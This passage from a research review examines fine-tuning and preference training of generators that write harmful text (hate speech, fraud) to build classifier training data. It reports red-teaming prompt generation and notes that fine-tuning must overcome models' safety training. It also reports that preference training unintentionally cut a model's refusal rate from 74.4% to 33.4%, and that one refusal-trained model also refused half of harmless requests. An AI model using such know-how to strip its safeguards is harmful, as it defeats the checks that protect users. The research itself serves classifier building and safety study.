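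The other datasets give less support. One contained passages from official reports on serious incidents involving vulnerable people. With 10 real and 10 randomly seeded texts per class, the separate models scored 0.347 and the untuned model 0.382. The separate models did better when two experts chose the seeds. The experts considered 43 of 100 labelled passages poor examples of their class. For a subtle category, choosing better seeds may therefore help more than adding a few more. The results on toxic comments are hard to interpret because the paper gives identical micro- and macro-averaged scores, nearly all below the 0.5 expected from guessing between two classes.

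The comparison also omits a single shared model that receives a label, which is the arrangement that matters most for a long taxonomy. The model trained on the whole dataset received no labels and trained on much more text than the separate models did, so its lower score could come from either difference.

Wullach, Adler and Minkov (2021), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, used far more examples. Their five datasets each had between 1,000 and 6,000 hateful texts. They trained one GPT-2 model of 764 million parameters on the hateful texts and another on the non-hateful texts, and the models then wrote short texts without any prompt. A BERT classifier trained on the same labelled data rejected about two thirds of the supposedly hateful texts.

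Some of the two thirds that the classifier rejected may still have been hateful. Wullach and colleagues kept only texts for which the classifier's confidence was above 0.7, and even without that threshold it found only 65% of the hateful texts in one dataset's test set. If it accepted 65% of hateful texts and 2% of others (the second figure is an assumption), an acceptance rate of one third would imply that about half the generated texts were hateful. Even with thousands of examples and a dedicated model, a large share of the generated texts may therefore not be hateful.

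Adding 240,000 filtered generated texts, half hateful and half not, to the human-labelled training data raised F1 for hate by an average of 10.1% for BERT, 13.2% for RoBERTa and 3.1% for ALBERT, mostly because the classifiers found more of the hateful texts. This is evidence that a generator that often misses the requested category can still help train a classifier if its output is filtered, at least when the classifier has only one kind of harm to recognise.

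Bayer, Kaufhold and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation in Natural Language Processing*, trained for much longer. To make the model memorise its examples, they fine-tuned a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 on each class for hundreds or thousands of epochs, depending on the size of the dataset. For short texts, they gave each training example a numbered marker, so that the same number would later prompt the model to recall that example. Some randomness in word choice kept the result from being an exact copy.

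Bayer and colleagues then removed generated texts whose numerical representation was too far from the average for the class. A person set the cutoff by inspecting the most distant texts that still passed. The full method raised classification accuracy by up to 15.5 points on an artificially small dataset. The method combines memorisation, randomness and filtering, so this gain does not show how the long training affected fidelity.

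### Requests for hate speech about a particular group

Casula and Tonelli (2024) report the most detailed check of a harm condition in *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection*. They wanted to improve detection of hate against groups that few datasets cover well. Their requests could specify whether a post should be hateful and which of seven kinds of identity it should concern: race, religion, origin, gender, sexuality, age or disability.

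Casula and Tonelli drew 1,000 seeds at random from 35,243 English social media posts that annotators had labelled for hatefulness and identity group. They generated text with OPT, T5 and the instruction-trained versions of both, OPT-IML and Flan-T5. The two OPT models had 1.3 billion parameters and the two T5 models 770 million. The researchers either trained each model on the seeds or put three matching examples in its prompt, in both cases with and without naming an identity group. They apparently left the number of training epochs at the software's default throughout.

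Each of the 16 resulting set-ups generated 100,000 posts, half of them in response to requests for hateful content. When requests named a group, they were split evenly among seven groups. A DeBERTa classifier trained on the same 1,000 seeds then rejected posts whose hatefulness did not match the request, but it did not check the group. The target was about 30,000 posts per set-up, half of them hateful. The whole procedure was repeated with five different draws of seeds.

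Two annotators checked 70 of the remaining posts from each set-up, or 1,120 altogether. On a tenth of these posts, their agreement (alpha) was 0.76 for hatefulness, 0.83 for the group and 0.82 for realism. The table covers the set-ups that named a group.

| Generator | Method | Hatefulness as requested | Group as requested | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Fine-tuning | 93% | 63% | 66% |
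| OPT | Three examples in prompt | 90% | 39% | 83% |
| OPT-IML | Fine-tuning | 96% | 53% | 66% |
| OPT-IML | Three examples in prompt | 90% | 57% | 79% |
| T5 | Fine-tuning | 83% | 59% | 80% |
| T5 | Three examples in prompt | All nonsense | All nonsense | 0% |
| Flan-T5 | Fine-tuning | 94% | 66% | 81% |
| Flan-T5 | Three examples in prompt | 89% | 36% | 84% |

#### What the check shows about fidelity

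The generators did much better than the 14% expected from choosing among seven groups at random, but between a third and two thirds of the posts were about the wrong group. A post matches the full request only if both its hatefulness and its group are right. The table does not give the share of posts that did, but it must be between 60% (94% + 66% − 100%) and 66% for fine-tuned Flan-T5, and between 25% and 36% for prompted Flan-T5. These figures combine requests for hateful and harmless posts, so the share for hateful requests alone could differ.

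Fine-tuning gave a higher rate of group matches than prompting for OPT and Flan-T5. OPT-IML did slightly better with prompting, but with 70 posts per set-up the difference is within sampling error. Averaged across the three models, the rate was 61% with fine-tuning and 44% with prompting. If the posts are independent, the 95% interval for the difference is about 7 to 26 percentage points. However, the two methods did not have equal information, because fine-tuning used all 1,000 seeds at once and each prompt contained only three.

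Naming the group also seems to have helped the generators get the hatefulness right. In all five comparisons where both versions produced readable text, accuracy on hatefulness was 2 to 20 points higher with a named group. Fine-tuned Flan-T5 scored 94% with a group and 74% without one. A more specific request may give a small model more guidance, though the experiment doesn't establish the reason.

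These scores cover only posts that passed the filter, so they don't show how few hateful posts passed in some set-ups. Of the 50,000 hateful posts requested from Flan-T5 by prompting, only about 300 passed, with or without a named group. With fine-tuned Flan-T5, about 14,000 passed with named groups and about 10,000 without. For OPT with named groups, prompting produced more passing posts than fine-tuning did, about 11,000 compared with about 500.

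In four set-ups, all 70 posts that the annotators read were nonsense, yet the filter had accepted between 11,000 and 15,000 posts as hateful in each. One thousand seeds were apparently too few to teach the filter to reject text unlike anything in its training data.

#### What the classifier tests show about usefulness

Casula and Tonelli then trained DeBERTa on the seeds plus the filtered posts and tested it on human-written posts. The scores below are F1 for the hateful class. "OPT" means OPT prompted with three examples and no named group, which was one of the two best set-ups that added only generated posts. The last column shows results for random word edits combined with posts from a T5 model fine-tuned with named groups.

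| Posts about | Seeds only | Seeds repeated | Random word edits | OPT | T5 and word edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.635 | 0.652 | 0.687 | 0.675 | 0.695 |
| Race | 0.696 | 0.740 | 0.771 | 0.758 | 0.778 |
| Origin | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.582 | 0.561 | 0.596 |
| Sexuality | 0.756 | 0.787 | 0.806 | 0.791 | 0.815 |
| Religion | 0.485 | 0.571 | 0.601 | 0.555 | 0.628 |
| Disability | 0.698 | 0.732 | 0.799 | 0.776 | 0.808 |
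| Age | 0.545 | 0.555 | 0.589 | 0.597 | 0.588 |
| All posts | 0.652 | 0.653 | 0.714 | 0.700 | 0.722 |

Random word edits, which take almost no computation, did better than any of the generators alone for every group except age. Combining them with T5 did slightly better still, raising F1 by 0.143 for religion, 0.110 for disability and 0.099 for origin compared with the seeds alone. But repeating the 1,000 seeds until there were 31,000 texts was enough to raise F1 by 0.086 for religion and 0.071 for origin. Oddly, repetition improved the score for every group but hardly changed the overall score.

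Better fidelity did not reliably make a better classifier. Prompted T5 without named groups wrote only nonsense in the sample that people checked, but training a classifier with its posts gave an F1 of 0.700, as high as any generator achieved alone. Fine-tuned Flan-T5 with named groups had the best group match, and its F1 was 0.696. Across the seven set-ups with a measured group match, the correlation between group match and F1 is about 0.33, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few points.

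The test probably explains much of this. As in Hartvigsen and colleagues' test, the classifier did not have to name a category, so if the generator was asked for a hateful post about religion and wrote one about race, the training label was still correct. The same post would have the wrong label if the classifier had to distinguish between several harm categories.

The ranking also depended on the test data. On HateCheck, a set of short test sentences built partly from templates, word edits combined with T5 scored 0.323 for hate against disabled people, while word edits alone scored 0.463. Word edits combined with OPT, which was also fine-tuned with named groups, scored 0.533.

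### More seeds in a prompted system

*ToxiCraft* (Hui, Guo and colleagues, 2024) varied the number of seed texts but did not train the generator. GPT-4 identified attributes of the seeds, wrote new texts from them and graded the results, and the system added altered versions of the best texts to the pool of seeds. Hui, Guo and colleagues then trained classifiers on the synthetic data. The table gives BERT's macro-averaged F1, as a percentage, on four datasets whose texts are labelled harmful or not harmful.

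| Seeds | Hateful and offensive tweets (AHSD) | Election tweets (HTPO) | Hateful and offensive posts (HASOC) | Sexist tweets (CMS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62.4 | 40.6 | 15.2 | 53.2 |
| 100 | 74.7 | 47.8 | 27.3 | 75.6 |
| 150 | 85.5 | 58.0 | 44.1 | 86.0 |
| 200 | 89.0 | 70.3 | 58.9 | 86.3 |
| All human labels instead | 86.0 | 74.0 | 58.2 | 85.2 |

More seeds improved results on all four datasets, and 200 seeds gave results close to or better than those from the full human-labelled sets. Some of the gain may not come from the generator, because the classifier appears to have been trained on the seeds as well, and 200 real examples are more useful than 50. The researchers also warn that GPT-4's training data may have included the AHSD tweets.

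Some of the lowest scores are hard to explain. About 22% of the HASOC posts were harmful, so a classifier that called every post harmless would have a macro F1 of about 44%, and one that called every post harmful would have about 18%. The score of 15.2% with 50 seeds is below both, so either the classifier was systematically wrong or the evaluation contained an error. This makes the steep improvement from 50 to 200 seeds less convincing.

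Hui and colleagues also report a "success rate" for GPT-4's texts, based on a target of 1,000 per dataset. The rate was 78.6% for AHSD, 75.2% for HASOC, 69.1% for CMS and 52.2% for HTPO. The paper never defines success. The researchers interpret the high rate for AHSD as a close match to the dataset, which suggests that they judged the texts by their content. They say the rate for HTPO may be low because the GPT models had special tuning on political topics, which suggests that the failures were refusals. Success could also mean passing GPT-4's own quality check.

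So none of these rates can be used as a measure of fidelity. Even if success meant a correct label, the labels only separated harmful from harmless text, so the rate would be closer to a harm rate.

On AHSD, GPT-4's success rate also barely changed with the number of seeds. It was 76% with 100 seeds and 78% with 200, a difference that sampling error could explain, while the classifier's F1 rose from 74.7% to 89.0%. For the older open model LLaMA2 13B, success fell from 42% to 32% as F1 rose from 10.8% to 38.7%. The additional seeds therefore improved the classifier in a way that the success rate did not measure.

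With prompted models, refusals can matter more than the number of examples. *ToxiLab* (2024), by many of the same researchers, compared open models on requests for political and hateful content. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA had a success rate of at least 85% for political content and at most 10% for hate. Mistral 7B reached at least 85% on both, and Gemma 7B refused to write any hateful content. A low score on one category can therefore result from refusals, even if the model interpreted the request correctly.

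### More passes or more examples

Training on more examples usually also means training for longer, so a comparison has to keep the two apart. The number of updates to the model's weights is

steps = n × E / B

where n is the number of training texts, E the number of epochs and B the batch size (how many texts the model processes before each update). With 420 seeds and a batch size of 14, three epochs take 90 steps. With 4,200 seeds, three epochs take 900. If the second generator is better, it could be because it saw more varied texts or because it had ten times as many updates. Training on the 420 seeds for 30 epochs would also take 900 steps, so comparing that generator with the one trained on 4,200 seeds would isolate the effect of new texts.

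The same confusion arises when researchers use classifier accuracy to measure the benefit of synthetic data. In *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?*, Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026) trained a classifier on 165 real patent texts and reached a micro F1 of 0.120. Adding synthetic texts raised the score to 0.702, but repeating the real texts until the training set was equally large raised it to 0.678, so about 96% of the apparent benefit came from the larger training set. Experiments that train a generator also need a control of this kind.

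Each additional synthetic text also seems to become less useful as their number grows. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026), on classification in several languages, synthetic and human-labelled texts were about equally useful for fine-tuning up to roughly 100 examples. Beyond that, more human-labelled texts kept improving the classifier, while the benefit of synthetic ones levelled off. At 400 examples, the gap was up to 10% for languages with few or moderate resources and up to 5% for the others. Low fidelity could cause such a plateau, but so could repetitive texts with correct labels.

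The clearest experiment on the length of generator training uses images. *Beyond Objects* (2025) fine-tuned an image generator on 10 photographs of each type of aircraft for 2,000 epochs, saved versions along the way, and measured the accuracy of classifiers trained on each version's images. With the paper's own method, accuracy rose from 68.7% at 200 epochs to 74.4% at 400, peaked at 1,000, and was lower at 2,000. An older method, DataDream, gained only about two points between 200 and 400 epochs but also peaked at 1,000.

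Since the photographs stayed the same, the early gain must have come from more passes over them. The later fall might mean that the generator had begun to copy its training images or had become worse at distinguishing types of aircraft, but classifier accuracy alone can't show which.

*Your Image Generator Is Your New Private Dataset* (2025) instead varied the amount of training data. It fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.0 on 2%, 5%, 10% or 100% of a real dataset, then generated the same number of images each time. Classifiers trained on these images became steadily more accurate as the generator was fine-tuned on more real data. The experiment also varied the prompts and the type of label, but it did not vary the length of training separately. If every generator trained for the same number of epochs, those with more data also had more updates.

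There is less evidence for text. Meng and colleagues saw generators get worse at distinguishing labels during training, but only in token probabilities, not in finished texts. Kumar and colleagues' result on new label tokens is about how long training took to converge. Edwards and colleagues trained for four epochs and Bayer and colleagues for thousands, but the two studies can't be compared directly because almost everything else differed too.

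A limited search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that tracked label fidelity by epoch or step, either in a current language model or with small adapters, which are extra weights trained while the rest of the model stays unchanged. The older results may not carry over to current models. These contain far more information about named categories than GPT-2 did, which should reduce the number of seeds needed, but many also have safety training that fine-tuning would first have to overcome.

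### A grid that would separate the two effects

A suitable experiment would train the same generator on different numbers of seeds and save it after different numbers of steps. With 14 categories and a batch size of 14, one epoch takes as many steps as there are seeds per category. The table shows how many epochs each combination would take.

| Seeds per category | 100 steps | 300 steps | 1,000 steps | 3,000 steps |
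|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| 30 | 3.3 | 10 | 33 | 100 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| 300 | 0.3 | 1 | 3.3 | 10 |

Moving down a column increases the number of different texts but keeps the number of updates fixed, while moving along a row adds passes over the same texts. If fidelity depended mainly on the number of updates, the generators in each column would score about the same. If it depended mainly on the number of different texts, it would rise down each column and change little along each row. The best training length might also depend on the number of seeds. For example, fidelity might peak at 300 steps with 10 seeds but still be rising at 3,000 steps with 300 seeds.

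The team would have to keep the learning rate constant after a short warm-up. Many training programs reduce it gradually towards the end, so a version saved at step 300 of a long run would differ from one produced by a run planned to end at step 300. The team would also have to save versions at fixed steps rather than choose the one with the lowest loss, since the category has so little influence on the loss.

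Each number of seeds would need several random draws. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments with 10 examples per class, the accuracy of classifiers trained with GPT-2's texts had a standard deviation of 3 to 10 points between draws, depending on the task. With five draws per row, the grid would require 20 training runs and produce 80 saved versions. If each version wrote 50 texts per category, a judge would label 56,000 texts. Sampling error for each version's macro-averaged fidelity would then be at most about two points, which is probably less than the variation between draws.

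The team should report fidelity, the harm rate, and the number of generated texts that nearly copy a seed. Without that number, the generator trained on 10 seeds for 300 epochs might look like the best in the grid because it repeats its training examples.

Two additional conditions would make the results easier to interpret. Prompting the untrained generator with examples from the same seeds would show whether fine-tuning was worth the effort. Repeating part of the grid with arbitrary codes as category names would test how much prior knowledge matters.

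People would have to check the judge at more than one point in the grid, because the judge's error rates can change as the generator changes. Checking one saved version of the generator from each of the four corners, with 100 texts per category, would take 5,600 human decisions.

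## Experiments on preference-based objectives

In theory, preference training should teach a category better than supervised fine-tuning does, because the two texts in a pair can be alike except in category. The experimental evidence is indirect. One team used preference training to make chatbots avoid a named topic, with good results. Another used it to try to make a model refuse harmful requests and saw no change in the model's behaviour. Neither team trained a generator to write texts in a requested category.

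### The DPO loss

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older form of preference training, developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to earn high rewards. DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model and trains on the pairs directly. The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(βΔ)

Δ = log [ p(x⁺ | c) / p_ref(x⁺ | c) ] − log [ p(x⁻ | c) / p_ref(x⁻ | c) ]

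Here c is the requested category, x⁺ the chosen text and x⁻ the rejected one. The generator in training is p, and p_ref is a frozen copy from before preference training. Each logarithm measures how much more or less likely a text has become, in nats, and Δ is the chosen text's change minus the rejected text's. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The larger the constant β, the less the generator has to move from the frozen copy to reach a low loss.

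Before training, Δ is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Each update pushes the probability of the chosen text up and that of the rejected text down, with a strength proportional to σ(−βΔ), which starts at 0.5. When Δ reaches 10 nats, this factor has fallen to 0.27 if β is 0.1 and to 0.007 if β is 0.5, so with the larger β the pair has almost no further influence on training.

### What a pair teaches

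The generator learns whatever most easily separates the chosen text from the rejected text. If a team requests fraud and chooses a good example of it, what the generator learns depends on which text the team rejects.

| Rejected text | Easiest lesson | Measure most likely to rise |
|---|---|---|
| A harmless complaint about a bank | Write harmful text | Harm rate |
| An equally harmful privacy violation in the same style | Write about fraud, not privacy | Fidelity among harmful texts |
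| A clumsy example of fraud | Write more convincingly | Realism |

Even a privacy violation in the same style leaves a shortcut. If fraud is the chosen category in every pair, the generator can lower the loss by making fraud more likely whatever the request. A team can close this shortcut by using the same two texts twice, with the categories exchanged. Let a be a text about fraud and b a privacy violation. When the request is for fraud (F), a is the better text, and when it is for privacy (P), b is. By Bayes' rule, the two differences in log-probability add up to

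[ log p(a | F) − log p(b | F) ] + [ log p(b | P) − log p(a | P) ] = log [ p(F | a) / p(P | a) ] + log [ p(P | b) / p(F | b) ]

The general probabilities p(a) and p(b) have cancelled, and only the link between text and category remains.

Suppose β is 0.1 and a generator learns to favour the fraud text by 10 nats under both requests. Its loss is 0.31 on the fraud request and 1.31 on the privacy request, an average of 0.81, which is worse than the 0.69 it started with. A generator that favours the right text by 10 nats under each request has an average loss of 0.31. No generator that ignores the request can get below 0.69 on exchanged pairs. In supervised fine-tuning, a generator that ignores the request can still get most of the possible reduction in loss by learning the style that all the seeds share.

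Exchanged pairs do not remove accidental differences between the categories. If the fraud seeds are all short and the privacy seeds are all long, the generator can still learn length instead of subject. Exchanged pairs also add no new texts. With 30 seeds in each of 14 categories, matching every seed with the 390 seeds from other categories gives 163,800 pairs but only 420 different texts. The team should leave out texts that belong to both categories, because rejecting one trains the generator against a text that fits the request.

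A team can instead build pairs from the generator's own output. It requests a category several times, has a judge label the results, and matches an accepted text with a rejected one. These pairs concentrate on mistakes the generator makes, but the judge's mistakes enter the training data. Suppose the generator's true fidelity is 55%, and the judge has 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate. If the judge's errors are random, 81% of the pairs are correct, 1% are reversed, and in the other 18% both texts fit the category or neither does. Random errors therefore mostly weaken the training signal. Systematic errors are worse, because if the judge regularly mislabels identity theft as fraud, the generator will learn to confuse them too.

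### When the chosen text becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so very different outcomes can have the same loss. The cases below are invented and use a β of 0.1.

| Outcome | Change in chosen text (nats) | Change in rejected text (nats) | Δ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Chosen text rises, rejected text falls | +5 | −5 | 10 | 0.31 |
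| Both rise | +12 | +2 | 10 | 0.31 |
| Both fall | −2 | −12 | 10 | 0.31 |

In the last row, the loss has improved from 0.69 to 0.31, although the chosen text is about a seventh as likely as before. Because probabilities add up to one, some other text must have become more likely.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement, defined as training that lowers the preference loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the chosen texts. It is harmless if the texts that become more likely are as good as the chosen ones. The paper calls it catastrophic if those texts are much worse, such as ones with the opposite meaning.

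They produced it in a very simple setting, where a model read a statement and answered with one token whether it agreed. They first gave the model a round of supervised training on the preferred answers, then trained it with DPO on a single statement, and repeated this for ten statements. The table gives the average probability of the preferred answer before training and at its lowest point.

| Model | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Before | Lowest | Answers that gained |
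|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | Some spellings of "sure", but also "maybe", "no" and "never" |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | Another spelling of "no", but also "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | Some spellings of "no", but also "yes" |

The probability that the preferred answer lost went to variants of it when the two answers had opposite meanings, but some often went to an answer with the opposite meaning when the two were similar. Earlier researchers had attributed this displacement to limited model capacity, training with many examples or long answers, or the supervised training beforehand. None of these is necessary for displacement, which Razin and colleagues also observed in models without the supervised step.

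Their explanation is that a model represents similar texts in similar ways, so pushing the rejected text down drags the chosen one with it. They measure this with a score based on the vectors the model computes internally as it reads a text. If H⁺ is the sum of these vectors for the chosen text and H⁻ the sum for the rejected text, the score is

⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

where the first term is the inner product of the two sums and the second is the squared length of H⁺. A higher score means that the texts are more alike from the model's point of view. Because the score uses sums, length matters too. If H⁻ pointed in the same direction as H⁺ but was 20% longer, the score would be positive.

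In a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues tried to make Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse unsafe requests more often through preference training. Its refusal rate on the benchmark SORRY-Bench fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, as probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the training pairs with high similarity scores prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a supervised term to the loss.

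The findings of *Unintentional Unalignment* imply a conflict in designing category pairs, although the paper does not study harm categories. The two texts in a pair should be as similar as possible so that the model learns only the difference in category, but similar texts are the most likely to cause displacement. A privacy violation that matches the preferred text in harmfulness and style is therefore the most informative text to reject, but also a risky one.

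The effect could appear in the matrix of requested and judged categories. In the invented matrix given earlier, 22 of the 40 texts requested as privacy violations were judged to be privacy violations, 10 were judged to be fraud and 5 harmless. Suppose that after training on privacy-and-fraud pairs, the same generator writes 20 privacy violations, 1 example of fraud, 3 of harassment and 16 harmless texts. Fidelity among harmful texts has risen from 63% to 83%, so the generator has learned to distinguish privacy violations from fraud well. But overall fidelity has fallen from 55% to 50%, because most of the probability taken from fraud went to harmless text.

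A fall in the probability of the chosen seed texts is not always a bad sign. A team wants many different examples of fraud, and each seed is a tiny part of what the generator could write. If a seed becomes less likely because other examples of fraud have become more likely, fidelity can rise while memorisation falls. The seeds' log-probabilities don't show whether this has happened or fidelity has dropped, so the team has to generate new texts and have them judged.

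*DPO-Shift* (2025) found displacement on test data as well as on the training pairs. Like several earlier papers, it attributes the problem partly to similarity between chosen and rejected texts. It also notes that common ways of building preference data make this similarity likely. In the UltraFeedback dataset, for example, several language models answered the same prompt and GPT-4 selected the better and worse answers.

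The supervised term that Razin and colleagues compared with filtering penalises any fall in the chosen text's log-probability. In the table's last row, the change lowers the DPO loss by 0.38. If the loss also included −0.2 · log p(x⁺ | c), the 2-nat fall in that log-probability would add 0.40, so the change would raise the total loss slightly. However, this term may bring back the weakness of supervised fine-tuning.

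### Teaching chatbots to avoid a named topic

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024). The researchers wanted a chatbot to avoid whatever topic its instructions named and discuss a related one instead. For example, an adviser on British universities should not bring up American ones. The named topic is a condition on the output, like the harm category given to a generator, but the chatbot must avoid it.

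The researchers used GPT-4 to list about 2,500 pairs of related topics, such as Nike and Adidas. Another language model, StableBeluga2 70B, wrote conversations in which the chatbot's last reply mentioned the forbidden topic. The same model then criticised that reply and rewrote it to remove the mention. The original reply became the rejected text and the rewrite became the chosen text, so the two shared a conversation and much of their content. The researchers discarded reply pairs if the rewrite still mentioned the topic.

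This produced 162,000 conversations. The team trained on 96% of the topic pairs and kept the rest for validation and testing, so the chatbots had not seen the test pairs in training. They trained two versions of the chatbot OpenHermes with DPO and a β of 0.5. The table shows how often each chatbot mentioned the forbidden topic in the test conversations, which were designed to provoke a mention.

| Chatbot | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
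|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes 7B after DPO | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes 13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes 13B after DPO | 34% | 15% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

The left column shows that, without the instruction, the chatbots mentioned such topics as often after training as before, so they had not learned to avoid the topics in general. Training changed how they responded to the instruction, and this change carried over to new topics. Similarly, a generator that had learned to follow category requests would write more about fraud when asked for fraud, but no more than before when asked for something else.

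GPT-4 judged whether a reply mentioned the topic. On 200 replies, it agreed with one annotator 98.5% of the time and with the other 94.5%, while the annotators agreed with each other 95.5% of the time. The annotators did not know which model had written a reply or how GPT-4 had labelled it.

Castricato and colleagues also tried classifier-free guidance at a strength of 1.5, which changed the results by at most one percentage point. Before training, the instruction made almost no difference to OpenHermes, so guidance had no useful difference to magnify, which fits the limit described earlier. Guidance did not help after training either, perhaps because the strength was modest.

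Most of the improvement came in the first epoch. On the validation conversations, the 7-billion-parameter chatbot avoided the topic 65.6% of the time before training, 80.2% after one epoch, 81.2% after two and 82.8% after three. The researchers suggest that the high β may explain the small later gains, which is plausible because a pair loses its influence sooner when β is large. One epoch already involved about 155,000 pairs and 2,400 updates, so it is unclear from these results how many epochs a team with 420 seeds would need, or whether so few seeds would be enough.

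Avoiding a topic is also easier than writing in a requested category. A chatbot can avoid American universities by discussing almost anything else, or by apologising and changing the subject, whereas only a narrow range of texts counts as fraud. The reported rates measure only whether the forbidden topic came up, not how often the chatbot discussed the preferred one. The paper also does not compare its method with supervised fine-tuning, which the researchers considered unsuitable for their data.

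### Good training scores without a change in behaviour

Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, report a case in which DPO appeared to work until they read the model's outputs. They were training a 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model to refuse harmful requests. In one of three DPO attempts, they paired good refusals with the model's own harmful answers and set β to 0.1.

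Training software usually reports a "reward" for each text, which is β times the change in its log-probability. The margin is the chosen text's reward minus the rejected one's, or βΔ. By the end of the run, the average reward for the chosen texts was +0.85 and the margin was 1.03. The chosen text had the higher reward in nearly every pair. Yet the model refused none of the 16 harmful requests that were not in the training data.

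Displacement can't explain this, because the refusals had become more likely. A reward of 0.85 at a β of 0.1 means that the average refusal's log-probability had risen by 8.5 nats, making it roughly 4,900 times as likely as before. The rejected answers had fallen by only 1.8 nats. The loss was about 0.31, the same as in the hypothetical example where both texts became less likely.

Menezes and colleagues point out that the training scores compare two complete texts, while a model that writes freely has to choose its first token first. Suppose a refusal has 40 tokens and the 8.5 nats are spread evenly among them. Each token then becomes only 1.24 times as likely. If the model began a refusal 1% of the time before training, it would do so about 1.24% of the time afterwards. A generator could fail in the same way if it gave a fraud text a much higher probability than a privacy violation but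 still began nearly every answer with a harmless text or a refusal.

The researchers describe the margin as perfect, but a margin has no maximum, and the loss of 0.31 could still have fallen. Longer training might have changed the model's behaviour. The test was also too small to rule out a modest improvement. It produced no refusals in 16 attempts, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 0% to 19% for the true refusal rate.

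Supervised fine-tuning did work on the next generation of the model. After the team trained it on refusals mixed with helpful answers and general material, its refusal rate on 218 new harmful requests rose from about 1–3% to 97.2%. The DPO run with the good training scores used the previous generation, different data and a much smaller test, so this is not a controlled comparison. The team also tried DPO on the new generation, using two outside datasets, one with about 28,400 pairs. They report that this also failed to make the model safe, but give no refusal rate.

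The supervised experiments show that training can teach a behaviour without teaching when to use it. In one version, about four fifths of the training examples were refusals. The model then refused all 16 harmful requests in a small test, but also 50% of 34 harmless ones. The final version kept the same number of refusals but added many more helpful and general examples. It refused 15 of the 16 harmful requests and only 12% of the harmless ones. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore teach a model when to use a behaviour if the data include enough examples that call for a different one. This approach is much less certain to separate 14 neighbouring categories than to separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

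Exchanged category pairs would allow a fairer comparison between DPO and supervised fine-tuning. Every text is chosen for one request and rejected for another, so a supervised run could use exactly the same texts, each with its own category. Both runs should start from the same generator and have the same number of updates. If exchanged pairs work as the theory predicts, DPO should raise fidelity among harmful texts more than supervised fine-tuning does. The harm rate needs a separate check, because displacement towards harmless text would appear there.

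### Category scores as rewards

A team can also train a generator without pairs, by having a judge score each text it writes and using the score as a reward. The usual aim is to maximise the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the generator has moved from its starting point. If training reached this aim exactly, the result would be

p*(x | c) ∝ p_ref(x | c) · exp( r(x, c) / β )

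where r is the reward. If r is the logarithm of the judge's probability for the requested category, the last factor becomes that probability raised to the power 1/β. This is the same form as classifier guidance, with 1/β as the guidance strength, except that training builds the adjustment into the weights.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a text that the judge accepts and 0 for any other, and the judge accepts 20% of the untrained generator's texts. The ideal result is an acceptance rate of 40% if β is 1 and 65% if β is 0.5. The mix of accepted texts stays the same, including the share that are false positives, so at a very low β the ideal generator's output is nearly the same as the untrained generator's output after the judge has filtered it. Actual training only approximates this ideal, and can increase the share of false positives.

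Using the judge's probability itself as the reward also moves the generator towards the most obvious examples. At a β of 0.1, a text to which the judge assigns a 99% probability of fraud gains about 49 times as much weight as one at 60%, even if both are fraud. Measured fidelity rises, but borderline examples become rarer.

In experiments on safety-testing prompts, *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) found that supervised fine-tuning with category labels gave higher coverage than the same training without them. Coverage rose further when a category-based reward was introduced alongside other changes. However, coverage doesn't measure whether each prompt matches its requested category, and although an independent judge rechecked another kind of label in the study, it did not recheck the harm categories.

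How a generator receives its condition may matter as much as the reward. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used rewards to train one model to follow a requested degree of caution, given as a number. They report more reliable control when the number was used to adjust some of the model's weights than when it was written in the prompt. The finding may not carry over to harm categories, which have no natural order, unlike degrees of caution.

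### The cost of a second goal

Besides the right category, teams may want examples that their current classifier gets wrong, because easy ones add little to its training. But rewarding a generator for causing classifier errors also rewards off-category texts. If a team requests fraud and the generator writes a harmless complaint, the classifier may correctly label it as not fraud, but the team will count that as an error.

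In an invented example, a classifier fails to recognise 80 of 200 texts requested as fraud, an apparent error rate of 40%. People find that 60 of those 80 are not fraud. The classifier therefore missed only 20 of the 140 actual fraud texts, or 14%, and the generator's fidelity is 70%. If the team added all 200 texts to the training data as fraud, 60 labels would be wrong, all of them among the 80 texts the classifier did not recognise, which had seemed the most valuable.

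Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models*, studied this conflict with images. Their method guides an image generator towards pictures that a given classifier mislabels. To keep the pictures in the requested category, it also rewards similarity between the picture and the category's name, as measured by CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same way. The guidance score is

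S = (the classifier's loss on the requested category) + λ · (similarity to the category name)

The weight λ controls how much the category matters, and a separate setting controls the overall guidance strength. The table shows the classifier's error rate on images generated at a fixed overall strength, for a dataset with 60 categories.

| Weight on category similarity (λ) | Classifier's error rate |
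|---|---|
| 0 | 41.3% |
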